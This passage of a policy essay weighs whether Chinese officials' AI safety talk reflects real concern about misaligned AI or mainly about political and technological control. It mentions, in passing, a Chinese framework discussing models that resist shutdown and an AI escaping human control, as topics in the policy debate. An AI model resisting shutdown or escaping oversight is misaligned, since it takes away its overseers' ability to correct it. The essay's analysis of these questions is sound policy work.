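Alex Colville of China Media Project answers Clark and the Carnegie researchers. He argues that AI safety in China means whatever companies have to do to get a chatbot approved, which puts political security first. Singer had cited the safety pledge by 17 Chinese companies as a sign of consensus with foreign developers. Colville replies that ten of those companies also contributed to the filing standard, which includes a long list of political risks. Two scientists who had written with Singer and Sheehan contributed to the standard too.

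In 2025 Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's work. Alibaba's named some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives. His deeper objection is that a state's power to shape public opinion through AI is itself a catastrophic risk, so China could fully meet its own definition of safe AI and still make the world less safe.

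Other sceptics stress China's focus on growth. AI Frontiers considered frontier safety secondary to development for China's leaders, both at home and abroad. It noted that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

Sheehan and Singer concede that political content dominates the binding rules, but reply that officials can add new concerns without dropping old ones. They also argue that TC260 wrote its framework mainly for Chinese readers. It published the 2025 version during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting a few days for the United Nations General Assembly. Colville accepts that scientists and policymakers should seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, but objects to treating the shared vocabulary as proof of shared aims.

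Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* supports the optimists' view that the scientists' concern is sincere. It reports that leading scientists made many of their warnings in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, without promoting them abroad, so the warnings are unlikely to have been meant to fool foreigners. But sincere scientists don't necessarily control budgets. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, yet his academy has produced little safety research.

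So far the sceptics have described the binding rules more accurately, while the optimists have better predicted what the guidance would say. Version 3.0 of the framework does not require companies to do anything about models that resist shutdown, but it does discuss them, which would be hard to explain if Chinese officials cared only about political content.

### Which loss of control?

This argument stems from a disagreement about what the leaders fear. They may worry about misaligned systems, or they may worry mainly about losing political control over information and technological control over valuable models.

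Arcesati's doubts about the first are hard to settle from the vocabulary. Sheehan notes in his annotations that "loss of control" has also meant AI-powered industrial systems going wrong. He also warns safety researchers against reading too much into "emergency response", because China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mostly with content.

The October export draft is a good example for sceptics. The Straits Times reported that MOFCOM used the phrase about human control to defend a rule on exports.

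The two fears do overlap in the worst case. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escapes human control has also escaped the Party's control. Webster likewise thinks that the disasters safety researchers fear are among those Xi wants to avoid, whatever else he means by control. A leader who cares only about the Party's power therefore still has a reason to prevent such disasters.

The difference matters most for a model that a Chinese company uses only in-house. A compulsory containment test for such models would be the best evidence that fear of misalignment had influenced policy. Export licences and more questions about political content would fit the other fear.

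Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, wants mandatory governance, including legal constraints, for deliberate misuse of AI. For accidents, he recommends rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance. Officials who agreed with him could sincerely fear misalignment and still choose technical standards over a statute.

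### How far to trust the experts

The foreign specialists are a small group who read and quote one another. DigiChina, which Webster edits, published Schaefer, Lu and Arcesati in the same collection. Webster cites Sheehan on the meaning of control. In Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), the host calls Sheehan "our good friend" and repeats his reading of Xi's line on open source. Agreement among five of them may be little stronger as evidence than one careful opinion, because they work from the same speeches and often know the same Chinese advisers.

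Several, like MIRI, also have a stake in the answer. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China shortly before the May summit to make "the American case" about loss of control, so they had reason to hope their hosts would listen. Concordia AI, which Tse runs, helped write the Shanghai laboratory's framework for frontier risks and gains influence if regulators adopt such ideas. Zhang Bo is chief scientist at a company that sells AI security. Supporters of export controls have the opposite incentive, since their case is stronger if Beijing is insincere. Evidence from all these sources may still be sound, but their interests are a reason to give more weight to claims that go against them, such as Sheehan and Singer's admission that China's leaders weigh development more heavily than risk.

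Logogram notes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party policy and may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They have more freedom while the leaders are undecided, so the open disagreement among Chinese legal scholars over an AI law is modest evidence that Beijing is still undecided about it. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that many academic debates had little effect on policy, while Sheehan gives scholars a larger role in shaping it.

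Nobody outside the government can see how ministries bargain over a draft. The Sinica discussion left open whether the CAC, the NDRC or some new body was in charge of AI safety. Specialists are more reliable on the content of published texts and which agency is drafting what than on when a rule will come. Sheehan called his reading of Xi's speech a "first draft analysis" and said he would watch how officials acted on the speech over the following year.
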